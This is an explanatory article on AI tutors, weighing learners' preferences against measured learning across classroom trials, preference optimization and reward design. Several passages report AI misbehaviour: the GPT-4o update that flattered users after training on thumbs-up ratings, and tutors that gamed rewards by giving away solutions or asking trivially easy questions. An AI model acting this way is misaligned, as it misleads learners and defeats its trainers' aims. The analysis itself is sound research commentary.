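Making a lesson harder helps if it makes students practice something they will need later, such as choosing a method. But harder lessons are not always better. The halting lecture was harder to follow and taught no more than the smooth one, and beginners usually learn more from worked examples than from struggling with problems.

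Knoll, Otani and colleagues (2017) looked at the same gap between feeling and learning in *Learning style, judgements of learning, and learning of verbal and visual information*. They used a questionnaire to measure people's preferences for words and pictures, then had them study word pairs and picture pairs and predict how well they would remember each pair. People with a stronger preference for a format expected to remember more in that format, but neither preference was related to what they actually remembered. Many people may believe the matching hypothesis partly because material in their preferred format feels easier to learn.

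### Physics students who learned more and felt they had learned less

The best-known classroom experiment on this question is *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019). The researchers randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to passive or active classes with the same content and handouts. Experienced and highly rated instructors lectured in the passive classes, while instructors in the active classes used established methods to get students to participate. The instructors didn't try to persuade anyone that either method was better.

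The study involved almost 150 Harvard undergraduates. Students in the active classes learned more than those in the lectures but felt they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, lecture students agreed more strongly that they had enjoyed the class, that the instructor was effective and that all their physics courses should be taught this way. The researchers repeated the experiment the next semester and got the same result.

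Here all the opinions favored one method and the test favored the other. A tutor that followed these students' preferences would lecture them.

The students had little experience of active classes, according to Boise State University's summary, so their first impressions may change. According to University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method*, the researchers think that students can discover the value of active classes for themselves over a semester, but that the mismatch may hurt their motivation before then. Deslauriers and McCarty, writing for TheScienceBreaker, recommend telling students early that mental struggle is a sign of deep learning. That advice goes slightly too far, because a student who is hopelessly lost is also struggling.

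Other studies of active teaching found different patterns:

- In a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. This agrees with the Harvard result, although it is only an association.
- Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to a workshop in which students either took part in an experiment or only heard about it. Taking part went with more knowledge and confidence, but not with greater satisfaction. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a difference in satisfaction.
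- In the medical school trial, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions, on all four questions and on both days. The researchers suggest that people who already have a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning, though the subject matter might also explain it.

Students in Harvard physics classes preferred the teaching method from which they learned less, but there is no simple rule for predicting when this will happen elsewhere. So we can't correct for students' misjudgment by assuming that the less popular method is better.

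### A chatbot that raised practice scores and lowered exam scores

AI tutors add another source of false confidence, because a student can get right answers without working them out. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied this with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 at a high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the fall of 2023. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without books or devices. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

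The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only the textbook and their notes. A second also had GPT Base, which was GPT-4 with a short instruction to help with the problem. A third had GPT Tutor, the same model with the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the full answer. The table shows each group's estimated average score, as a share of the available points.

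| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score | How students thought they did on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% | |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% | About as well as the textbook group |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% | Better than the textbook group |

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower on the exam, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice but no better on the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would think both tools worked very well.

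The most likely explanation is that students with GPT Base copied its answers. Their most common messages were the text of the question and requests for the answer. The model was right only about half the time, and its errors in reasoning lowered practice scores. If students had studied the faulty solutions and believed them, these errors should have carried over to the matching exam problems, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign that they did. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would raise practice scores further, but copying a correct answer gives a student no more practice than copying a wrong one.

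After each exam, students answered a short survey. The GPT Base group did worse than the textbook group but didn't think they had. The GPT Tutor group thought they had done better, although they hadn't, and rated the practice session as more useful for the exam. Neither group's answers about how much they had learned differed clearly from the textbook group's. Students with either tool also said they would give up more exam time to have its help, about two minutes more for GPT Base and four for GPT Tutor. That may be reasonable, since the tool would have helped them with the exam questions.

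The study shows that students can fail to notice a loss of learning even right after taking an exam. The exam came immediately after practice, so the study didn't measure what students remembered weeks later.

### When students liked the AI and learned more

Other experiments found that students learned more with a tool they liked. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of the students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. These students scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than the others on a test without AI, and the gain was still there a week later. They also rated the task 13% more enjoyable, and 88% of those who used AI found it helpful.

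These students had the ordinary ChatGPT without safeguards, much like GPT Base, but they used it differently. Forty-four percent used it to explain difficult ideas and only 16% to draft text. Their test covered facts and concepts, which a student can learn by reading an explanation, whereas the students in Turkey had to solve problems. However, students who had been allowed AI broke the rules more often during the test, which may have inflated their scores.

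The effect was even larger in a small experiment in a Harvard physics course. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that students using an AI tutor learned more than twice as much as in their usual class, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. Rojas et al. (2025) compared sections of a course with and without structured access to AI. Students with access gave the course better evaluations and felt more confident and engaged, but their exam scores were no higher.

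Enjoyment may be a poor guide to learning even when it rises along with scores. ChatGPT may have made the Middlebury task more pleasant by doing some of the writing and more instructive by explaining hard ideas. An enjoyment rating for the whole session would be of little use to a developer who wanted to know which of two explanations teaches more. The developer would have to compare the explanations themselves.

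### A tutor that pupils hardly use

One reason to take preferences seriously is that no one learns from a tutor they don't use. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 elementary pupils across two US school districts. The schools were supposed to give each pupil at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks. The company that provides the tutor says pupils typically start to benefit at 30 minutes a week.

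Of the pupils assigned to work alone, only 61% in one district and 53% in the other ever used the tutor. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. Pupils who used it tended to be higher achievers already, so those who most needed reading practice got the least.

The other pupils worked in small groups with a member of the after-school staff in the first district and an older pupil in the second. These helpers encouraged them and solved technical problems but did not teach reading. Although the groups spent part of each session talking, they used the AI tutor about one minute more a week in the first district and four minutes more in the second. They also read 71% and 80% more stories, respectively. Their reading scores did not improve. The estimated effects were slightly negative in both districts, but well within the range of chance.

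With so little use, even an excellent tutor would have had almost no effect. A trait-adaptive tutor that children liked enough to use for 30 minutes a week might teach more than a better-designed one they avoided. But the trials don't show that dislike caused the low use. Robinson and colleagues didn't report whether pupils enjoyed the tutor, and use differed greatly between schools, which suggests that timetables and staff mattered a lot. Having a person in the room increased use, and this didn't require inferring the pupils' personalities.

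In a meta-analysis of 41 studies, *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) found that giving people a choice increased their interest in a task for its own sake by about 0.3 standard deviations, and also increased their effort and performance. This is a good reason to give students choices, but many of those choices can be unrelated to the teaching method. For example, a student can decide whether an equation is about football or concert tickets and still get the same practice with the minus sign.

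### Do learners know what help they need?

If learners were good at judging what they need, a tutor could offer several kinds of help and let them choose. Results from letting learners choose are mixed. Karich, Burns and Maki (2014) pooled studies of educational software that let students control features such as pace and order, and found an average effect on learning close to zero (0.05).

The best evidence in favor of learners is a Berlin experiment reported in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025). In it, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study an economics text. Some had only the text, some could also use an AI tutor throughout, and some could use the tutor only after ten minutes of reading. The researchers expected the enforced reading to help because they thought students would otherwise turn to the tutor too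 soon.

On a test without help, students with free access to the tutor scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait to use the tutor scored 0.13 higher than the text-only group, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 difference between free access and waiting was not quite significant (p = 0.066), but the results don't support making students wait. Students with free access read for nearly six minutes on average before asking anything and then asked more as time went on, while those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could.

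Yet the students' stated beliefs were a poor guide to what worked. When the researchers asked how long someone should read before using the tutor, the average answer was 15 to 17 minutes in every group. Students with free access ignored this advice and did best. The two groups with a tutor were also about equally confident in their scores, although only one had clearly gained. A tutor that asked students for their preferred arrangement might therefore have given them a worse one than the one they chose in practice.

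Fischer and colleagues also describe a paradox in which delayed access made studying more enjoyable and free access made it more effective, but the evidence for the difference in enjoyment is weak. Enjoyment rose by 0.31 standard deviations with delayed access and 0.20 with free access, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.39). The tutor barely helped students who said it was important to them not to get bored, while the others gained about 0.5 standard deviations. This result is more suggestive, but it was one of several subgroup comparisons and needs to be replicated.

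Another drawback of free choice is that many people decline help. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) studied 885 college students training to be tutors. In some lessons, learners could ask a language model to comment on their written answers. They received comments in only about a third of those lessons, partly because some requests failed. Of the 332 who rated the comments, 94% called them helpful.

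That figure is weak evidence about learning, because it comes only from people who chose to ask for comments and then to rate them. Learners who received comments scored 0.10 standard deviations higher than those who didn't, but they may have been keener to begin with. Offering the comments made no detectable difference to scores, and the estimate was slightly negative (−0.08). After Thomas and colleagues adjusted for how likely each learner was to ask for comments, they found a significant benefit in two of the seven lessons. The comments may well help people who use them, but the trial leaves this uncertain.

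### Time spent and learning per hour

Both sides of this argument can be right, because how much someone learns from a tutor depends on how long they use it and how much they learn per hour. Their preferences affect the time they spend much more reliably than their learning per hour.

Suppose mixed practice raises a student's test score by 0.10 standard deviations per hour, and watching the tutor solve problems raises it by 0.06. These numbers are invented, and real gains would slow as the hours add up. Over two hours of lessons, students would gain 0.20 from practice and 0.12 from watching, though they may prefer to watch.

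If the students instead work at home, they can stop whenever they like. If they would practice for two hours but watch for four, they would gain 0.20 from practice and 0.24 from watching. Watching teaches more only if students spend more than about 1.7 times as long on it (0.10/0.06). A slight preference is unlikely to increase their time that much.

A large percentage increase in use can also amount to very little extra time. In the second district of the reading trials, human support raised use by about 85%, but use had been so low that this added only about 98 minutes per pupil over the whole program. However, extra time may explain the gain in the Taipei trial.

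Developers can separate how well a tutor teaches from how much students use it by testing each version twice. In one test, everyone uses the tutor for the same length of time, which shows how much it teaches per hour. In the other, students use it as much as they like, which shows whether they use a more pleasant version enough to make up for any loss in learning per hour. Neither test requires a guess about anyone's personality, and the tutor's records show whether a student has stopped logging in.

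### When liking and learning agree

The table compares what learners thought with how they did on tests without help.

| Study | What learners liked better or felt they learned more from | What they learned more from |
|---|---|---|
| Deslauriers and colleagues | Lectures | Active classes |
| Kornell and Bjork | Blocked study, or no difference | Mixed study |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Smooth lecture | No clear difference |
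| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor and textbook | GPT Tutor, on some questions | No clear difference |
| Rojas et al. | Course with AI | No clear difference |
| Allen and Baughman | No clear difference | Taking part in the experiment |
| Contractor and Reyes | Studying with AI | Studying with AI |
| Harvard physics tutor, reported by KQED | AI tutor | AI tutor |

Students are most likely to prefer a lesson that teaches them less when it spares them work they will have to do alone in the test. Finished solutions, smooth lectures and blocks of identical problems all make lessons easier in this way. The risk is greater if students judge the lesson as soon as it ends, before they have tried to use what they learned, and if they have little experience of the harder method.

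Liking a tutor and learning from it are more likely to go together when the pleasant option removes an obstacle unrelated to the skill. A clearer diagram, a faster reply or an explanation of an unfamiliar word can make a lesson easier and more useful. They are also more likely to go together when students can decide how long to study, because students then spend more time with a tutor they like. Experience may help too, as it perhaps did for the medical students, but the students in Turkey misjudged how they had done on an exam they had just taken.

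For the student who keeps losing the minus sign, this suggests letting them choose the tutor's tone and the topics of the word problems, and taking complaints about confusing explanations seriously. It doesn't suggest letting them replace practice with watching just because watching feels more productive. If they want to skip ahead, the tutor can set two or three mixed equations and let them move on if they get those right.

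## Training a tutor on learners' preferences

A developer can use students' choices between lessons to change how the tutor teaches. Preference optimization means training or steering a model toward the responses that people choose or rate highly. It is a standard step in turning a language model into a chatbot, and Google has used it for tutoring. *LearnLM* (2024) describes how the company collected human preference data to train a version of its Gemini model for education.

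Preference optimization makes a tutor more likable, but it improves the tutor's teaching only if students tend to learn more from the answers they like.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a student asks for help with 5 − 2x = 11 and the tutor shows two answers. Answer A is a complete solution. Answer B is a question: "What could you do to both sides to get rid of the 5?" The student picks A, and other students make similar choices.

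Developers usually analyze such choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score. If the scores of A and B are a and b, then

probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^(b − a))

The probability that a student picks A depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. A developer works backwards from the choices, so if students pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons, A's score is about 1 point higher. Students may have picked A because it was clearer or just because it finished the homework sooner, and the developer can't tell which from the score.

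RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* divides the classic method into three steps. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model on those choices to score new answers, and then adjust the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the original model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the last two steps. It uses the same formula, but an answer's score depends on how much more likely the chatbot has become to give it:

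score = β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

The constant β controls how far training moves the chatbot from the original version. Suppose β is 0.5 and training makes answer A four times as likely as before and answer B a quarter as likely. The scores then differ by about 1.4, which corresponds to people choosing A over B 80% of the time. Training adjusts the chatbot's probabilities until the formula fits people's choices as well as possible.

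### One score for everyone or one for each learner

Suppose 70% of students choose the complete solution nine times out of ten, and the other 30% choose the guiding question just as often. The complete solution is chosen in 66% of all comparisons. A tutor that gives each answer a single score for all students would send everyone the complete solution, including the 30% who usually prefer the guiding question.

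A personalized tutor estimates separate scores for each student or group. The complete solution scores about 2.2 points higher than the alternative in the larger group and about 2.2 points lower in the smaller one, so each group gets the answer it likes. This crossover in preference does not imply a crossover in learning, and more data on students' choices would not reveal one.

*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to tutoring. The researchers trained one version of a tutor to explain and demonstrate, and another to ask questions and let the student reason. After each reply from the student, a separate program picks the version that seems to fit the student's preference. The students were language models with hidden preferences, and the researchers measured how well the tutor fitted those preferences, how satisfied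 the simulated students were and how many factual errors the tutor made. A tutor could do well on all three measures by lecturing every student who likes lectures, even though the physics students at Harvard learned less from lectures.

### The TutorDuel benchmark

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* introduced a test of such methods, called TutorDuel, in October 2026. The tutor can answer in six styles: rigorous proof, worked examples, Socratic questioning, intuition and analogy, a concise cheat sheet, and patient step-by-step coaching. Each student asks 24 questions. For each question, the tutor shows answers in two of the styles, and the student picks one.

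The researchers' own method, CODuel, describes a student's preferences with seven numbers. Six represent how much the student likes each style, and the seventh represents how closely the student's choices follow an AI rater's estimate of which style suits the question. CODuel uses these numbers to score each style for each question, then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference between two styles' scores into the probability that the student chooses one over the other.

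Twenty-four choices provide little evidence for estimating seven numbers, so CODuel starts its estimate for each new student from the pattern of preferences among earlier students. It does this only while that pattern predicts choices better than estimating each student's preferences from scratch.

The benchmark compares the displayed answers with the best available one and adds up how much less the student likes them. A score of 0% is no better than showing random pairs of answers, and 100% means always showing the student's two favorites. The table gives results for three sets of 350 simulated students.

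| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| The same two styles for everyone | 5–22% |
| CODuel without information from earlier students | 27–30% |
| Best competing method | 33–38% |
| CODuel | 44–48% |

Personalization clearly helped the tutor find answers that these students liked. But the researchers wrote the differences in taste into the students' profiles, so the results are little evidence of how much real students differ.

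A language model simulated the students and chose between answers for them, so no real students took part. As a check, two of the researchers read 204 of the comparisons and judged which answer the described student would prefer. The model's choices matched one researcher's judgments 74% of the time and the other's 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other about 70% of the time. The model can therefore simulate a described student's choices about as well as these two researchers could.

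The researchers did not measure learning, and they warn that the style a student prefers may not be the one that best helps them learn. They recommend that a real tutor combine preferences with measures of learning.

### What the best-liked of 16 answers teaches

A simple example shows how much this warning could matter. Suppose a tutor drafts 16 answers to a question and sends the one the student will like most. Each draft also has a learning value, which is how much it would raise the student's score on a later unassisted test. We can measure liking and learning value in standard deviations from the average draft.

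If liking follows a bell curve, the best-liked of 16 drafts is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in liking. If liking and learning value are jointly normal (both follow bell curves and their relation is linear), that draft's learning value is on average 1.77 times the correlation between the two, in standard deviations above the mean.

With a correlation of 0.3, the best-liked draft is about 0.53 standard deviations above average in learning value. This is better than picking at random, but if the tutor could select directly for learning value, its chosen draft would be 1.77 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of −0.2, the best-liked draft is about 0.35 standard deviations below average, and the student would learn more from a draft picked at random.

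| Number of drafts | Learning value if the correlation is 0.3 | Learning value if the correlation is −0.2 | Learning value if the tutor selects for it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.31 | −0.21 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.53 | −0.35 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 2.51 |

If the correlation is negative, selecting from more drafts makes the result worse, even though the student likes the answers more and more.

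The example assumes that the drafts are independent and that the tutor predicts liking perfectly. If its predictions correlated at 0.8 with actual liking, the gain of 0.53 would shrink to about 0.42. The gains are also measured in standard deviations across drafts, not across students. If all 16 drafts teach about equally well, even 1.77 standard deviations may be a tiny gain on a test.

The most doubtful assumption is that how much an answer teaches rises in a straight line with how much students like it. Among ordinary answers, students may prefer the clearer ones, which also teach more. But the answers they like most may be those that flatter them or do all the work for them. Liking and learning would then be positively correlated across all drafts, but selecting strongly for liking could still pick drafts that teach poorly.

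Nobody knows how closely students' liking for a given tutor's answers correlates with what they learn from them. The correlation probably varies between subjects and students, so developers have to measure it. They could send students randomly chosen answers, record how much each student likes them, and later set a similar problem for the student to solve without help. They would then compare answers given to the same student, because students who like most answers may also be better at algebra.

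This takes a lot of data. Suppose the score on the later problem has a correlation of only 0.1 with the answer's learning value, because luck and earlier knowledge matter much more. A true correlation of 0.3 between liking and learning value would then appear as a correlation of about 0.03 between liking and the score. An 80% chance of detecting that would require roughly 8,700 answers, which is feasible for a large platform but not for a single class.

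### How a profile confirms itself

A tutor that learns from a student's choices also decides which options the student sees. Suppose the student is tired on the first evening and picks complete solutions over guiding questions three times. The tutor records a preference for complete solutions and from then on offers only a short complete solution and a long one. After a month, the record contains 60 choices, all for complete solutions, because the tutor stopped offering guiding questions after the first evening.

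This record is not strong evidence of a stable preference, because the student had no chance to choose anything else after the third question. It would look the same if they had started to prefer guiding questions in the second week.

Acting on an inferred preference may also make it real. A student who always gets complete solutions doesn't practice starting problems, so guiding questions become harder and less appealing. One student's profile can also affect other students. CODuel, for example, uses earlier students' choices as the starting point for each new student, and those choices depended on what the tutor had shown them.

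TutorDuel can't be used to measure how serious this problem is, because its students' preferences stay fixed during a session. CODuel sometimes shows a less promising pair of answers if the student's choice would be informative, but this made almost no difference in the researchers' tests. CODuel also uses these choices to learn what the student likes rather than what helps.

A partial remedy is to keep offering some answers at random. Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, did something similar in a tutoring service for Dutch high-school students. Their system chose among 20 teaching strategies, mostly according to the subject. It used its top choice 80% of the time and otherwise picked at random, with better odds for strategies it rated highly.

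Students went on to do exercises after 28% of the conversations with a randomly picked strategy and 19% of those with the top choice. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that experimenting put students off. A tutor that keeps a profile would need to include styles the profile rates poorly in its random picks, since it has the least evidence about those.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

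User ratings helped make ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also reports that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

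OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because of the users' response. That response could not have exposed the problem, since a model that has learned to please people will also do well in a test of whether it pleases them.

The case is limited evidence about tutors because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not measure learning. But a tutor trained to earn thumbs-up ratings could fail in the same way. If a student turns 5 − 2x = 11 into 2x = 6 and asks whether that looks right, the tutor might agree instead of pointing out the sign error.

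In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI rightly observed that a single default personality can't suit all of its 500 million weekly users. But separate profiles based on the same ratings would not have solved the sycophancy, because each user would have received their own kind of flattery.

### Ratings from teachers

Teachers may know better than students what helps students learn. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators and other experts compared pairs of AI tutors. One complained that a tutor "simply gave the answers," which many students would have seen as a reason to pick it.

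In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech collected teaching assistants' judgments of feedback during normal grading in a university probability course. For each student's answer, a teaching assistant saw two drafts of feedback and could choose one, edit it or write something new. An edited or new version counted as better than both drafts. After each assignment, they retrained their model on these choices using direct preference optimization (DPO).

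In a blind comparison, ten current and former members of the course staff preferred the model's feedback to GPT-4o's by 56.8% to 40.2%, and rated it as more insightful. But the researchers aimed to match teachers' preferences, and did not test whether students learned more from the feedback. In the GRE trial, experts' preferences among lesson plans predicted students' gains poorly.

GPT-4o's automatic ratings give some reason for caution. The trained model's feedback scored higher for positive tone than feedback from GPT-4o or the teaching assistants, but it scored only 0.16 out of 1 for suggesting improvements, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for the assistants. Some of the students' work was correct and may have needed no suggestions, but busy teachers may also like feedback that is pleasant and easy to approve.

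A written rubric makes the standard explicit, but someone still has to decide how much each item counts. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) combined eight ratings of a tutor's response into a preliminary score. It gave a weight of 1.0 to locating the student's mistake, 0.25 to not revealing the answer and 0.05 to tone. Revealing the correct answer lowered a response's score by only 0.125 points. Only a test of students' learning could confirm whether these weights are sensible.

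### Predicting whether the next answer will be right

A developer can also reward the tutor for what students do instead of what anyone thinks of its answers. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a tutor partly on whether the student was likely to get the next step right. They collected several possible tutor messages for each point in a conversation and scored each one:

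score = λ × predicted chance of a correct reply + (1 − λ) × rubric score

One model predicted how likely a student was to reply correctly to each tutor message, and GPT-4o rated the message for accuracy, useful hints and similar qualities. The researchers weighted the two scores equally (λ = 0.5) and used DPO to train a small model to favor higher-scoring messages.

The trained tutor raised the average predicted chance of a correct reply to 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for human tutors. It did about as well as GPT-4o on the rubric.

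The trained tutor achieved this mainly by asking easier and more concrete questions. In one conversation, a student had to work out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 for half a dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked the student to divide $50 by 2, which raised the predicted chance of a correct reply from 0.59 to 0.84.

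A tutor can always make the next answer more likely to be right by asking for less. A smaller step may be what a struggling student needs, but it can also leave out what the student is meant to learn. A student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding profit, and asking for 11 − 5 as a step in solving 5 − 2x = 11 gives no practice with the minus sign. The students in Turkey whose GPT-4 tutor gave hints more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the exam.

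The rubric limits this problem because it also rewards helping the student make progress. But the researchers worked only with predictions rather than real students' replies, and they call for tests with real students and longer-term outcomes.

### Rewarding a simulated student's test results

The reward can also come from a test after the lesson. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Training a tutor this way takes thousands of practice conversations, so developers use simulated students.

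Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, point out a flaw in an earlier version of this method. It tested the simulated student on the problem the tutor had just taught, with the conversation still visible, so the easiest way for the tutor to earn a high reward was to state the answer.

They made three changes. The student has to solve a new problem that works the same way, and it can see its own messages from the lesson but not the tutor's. The tutor loses its reward if it says anything false or gives away the solution.

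If the simulated student solves the new problem in 40% of attempts before the lesson and 55% afterwards, it has made a quarter of the possible gain. The tutor's reward is then 0.25, less a discount if its messages or reasoning were too long. The researchers trained versions of a small tutor with some of these changes removed:

| Version | Simulated gain on a new problem | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
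|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 0.25 | 31% |
| No penalty for errors or giving away the solution | 0.23 | 61% |
| Test on the same problem instead of a new one | 0.23 | 47% |

The simulated student gained about as much whichever tutor taught it, even when the tutor usually gave away the solution. The researchers therefore needed a separate rule to discourage tutors from giving solutions away. Each version of the tutor came from only one training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

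The training also changed how a larger version of the tutor taught. It asked students to justify a step in 22% of its teaching moves, up from 9%, which seems useful. It stopped asking for independent work, because the reward came after a single problem and such work helps later. It also explained much less, which may be bad for beginners, who tend to learn more from worked examples.

More realistic simulated students would help. *StudentSim* describes simulators trained on individual learners' records. The researchers used these simulators to train a chess tutor, which experts rated more highly than one trained with an ordinary chatbot playing the student. However, the researchers scored the simulators partly on how readily they reached the correct response after guidance, whereas a real student may stay confused. They also judged the tutor by experts' ratings rather than by whether anyone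 improved at chess.

Simulated students also make different mistakes from real ones. When Scarlatos and colleagues compared them with real math tutoring, simulators trained on real conversations reproduced a student's actual error only 5% to 8% of the time. A tutor trained with these simulators could learn to correct errors that real students seldom make.

The Dutch trial shows that gains in simulation can disappear with real students. Chang and colleagues had a language model grade each conversation on 14 teaching criteria. Their system scored 0.694 with simulated students, compared with 0.647 for the platform's standard instructions, but with 359 real students the scores were 0.565 and 0.569. In simulation, the system came to favor having the student explain the topic to the tutor, but with real students it switched to supportive, step-by-step coaching.

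### Waiting for a real test

The most direct signal of learning is a test that real students take without help, days or weeks after the lesson. A tutor can't raise their scores by being charming, asking trivial questions or giving away answers. It could still teach to the test, so the problems should vary.

The main drawback is that such data accumulate slowly. A student can make 24 choices between answers in one evening but might take only one test a week. Suppose one teaching style raises a student's weekly test score by 0.1 standard deviations more than another, and the score varies by 0.5 standard deviations from week to week for other reasons. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take 784 tests, or about 15 years. A tutor therefore can't learn from test scores alone which of two similar styles is better for a particular student.

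Many students also skip optional tests. In the Dutch trial, most conversations led to no exercises that day, which left too little data to compare students' accuracy. When students do take a test, it comes after dozens of messages, so it is hard to tell which messages contributed to the result. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* identifies this as a general problem in training tutors.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by pooling data from many students. About 3,100 students, split evenly between two versions of a tutor, would be enough to detect an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations. A comparison of that size can identify the better version for students in general, but finding out which version suits which kind of student takes far more students.

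### Combining preferences with measures of learning

Preferences are plentiful and test results are scarce, so a sensible tutor would use both. In the example with 16 drafts, suppose that liking and learning value have a correlation of −0.2. Suppose also that the developer has an estimate of learning value that has a correlation of 0.5 with the true value, and that its errors are unrelated to liking. The tutor could use liking, the estimate, or their sum.

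| How the tutor picks from 16 drafts | Learning value | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Best liked | −0.35 | +1.77 |
| Highest estimated learning value | +0.88 | −0.18 |
| Highest sum of the two | +0.39 | +1.18 |

Adding the two roughly halves the gain in learning per answer, but students like the answers much more. This could be worthwhile if students would otherwise stop using the tutor, but not in a class where they have to use it. *PEARL* (2026) similarly combines correctness, the teaching process and emotional support in its reward, though with simulated students.

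The right weights depend on how much more students use a tutor they like. A developer could try different weights with different groups of students, let them use the tutor as much as they want, and give everyone the same unassisted test at the end of term.

It may be simpler to use learners' preferences only for matters such as tone, and to use test results to decide whether a student must attempt a problem before seeing the solution.

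### A profile that learners can see and change

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* also recommends letting students see and change the style the tutor uses with them. A student can then fix a profile based on one evening when they were tired, which the tutor might otherwise take months to correct itself.

It helps if the profile records the student's choices rather than conclusions about the student. The student can check an entry like "You chose complete solutions in 8 of 10 comparisons in September", but may simply believe "You learn best from complete solutions", which those choices don't support. The entry could also include how often the tutor had offered guiding questions, so that the student can tell whether they ever had a real choice.

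Students are not always right about what helps them, so the profile should include test results where they exist. For example, a student might see that they solved three of ten equations a week after watching solutions and six of ten a week after practicing. These numbers are too small to prove that practice works better for them, but they are a reason to try practice again before switching it off.
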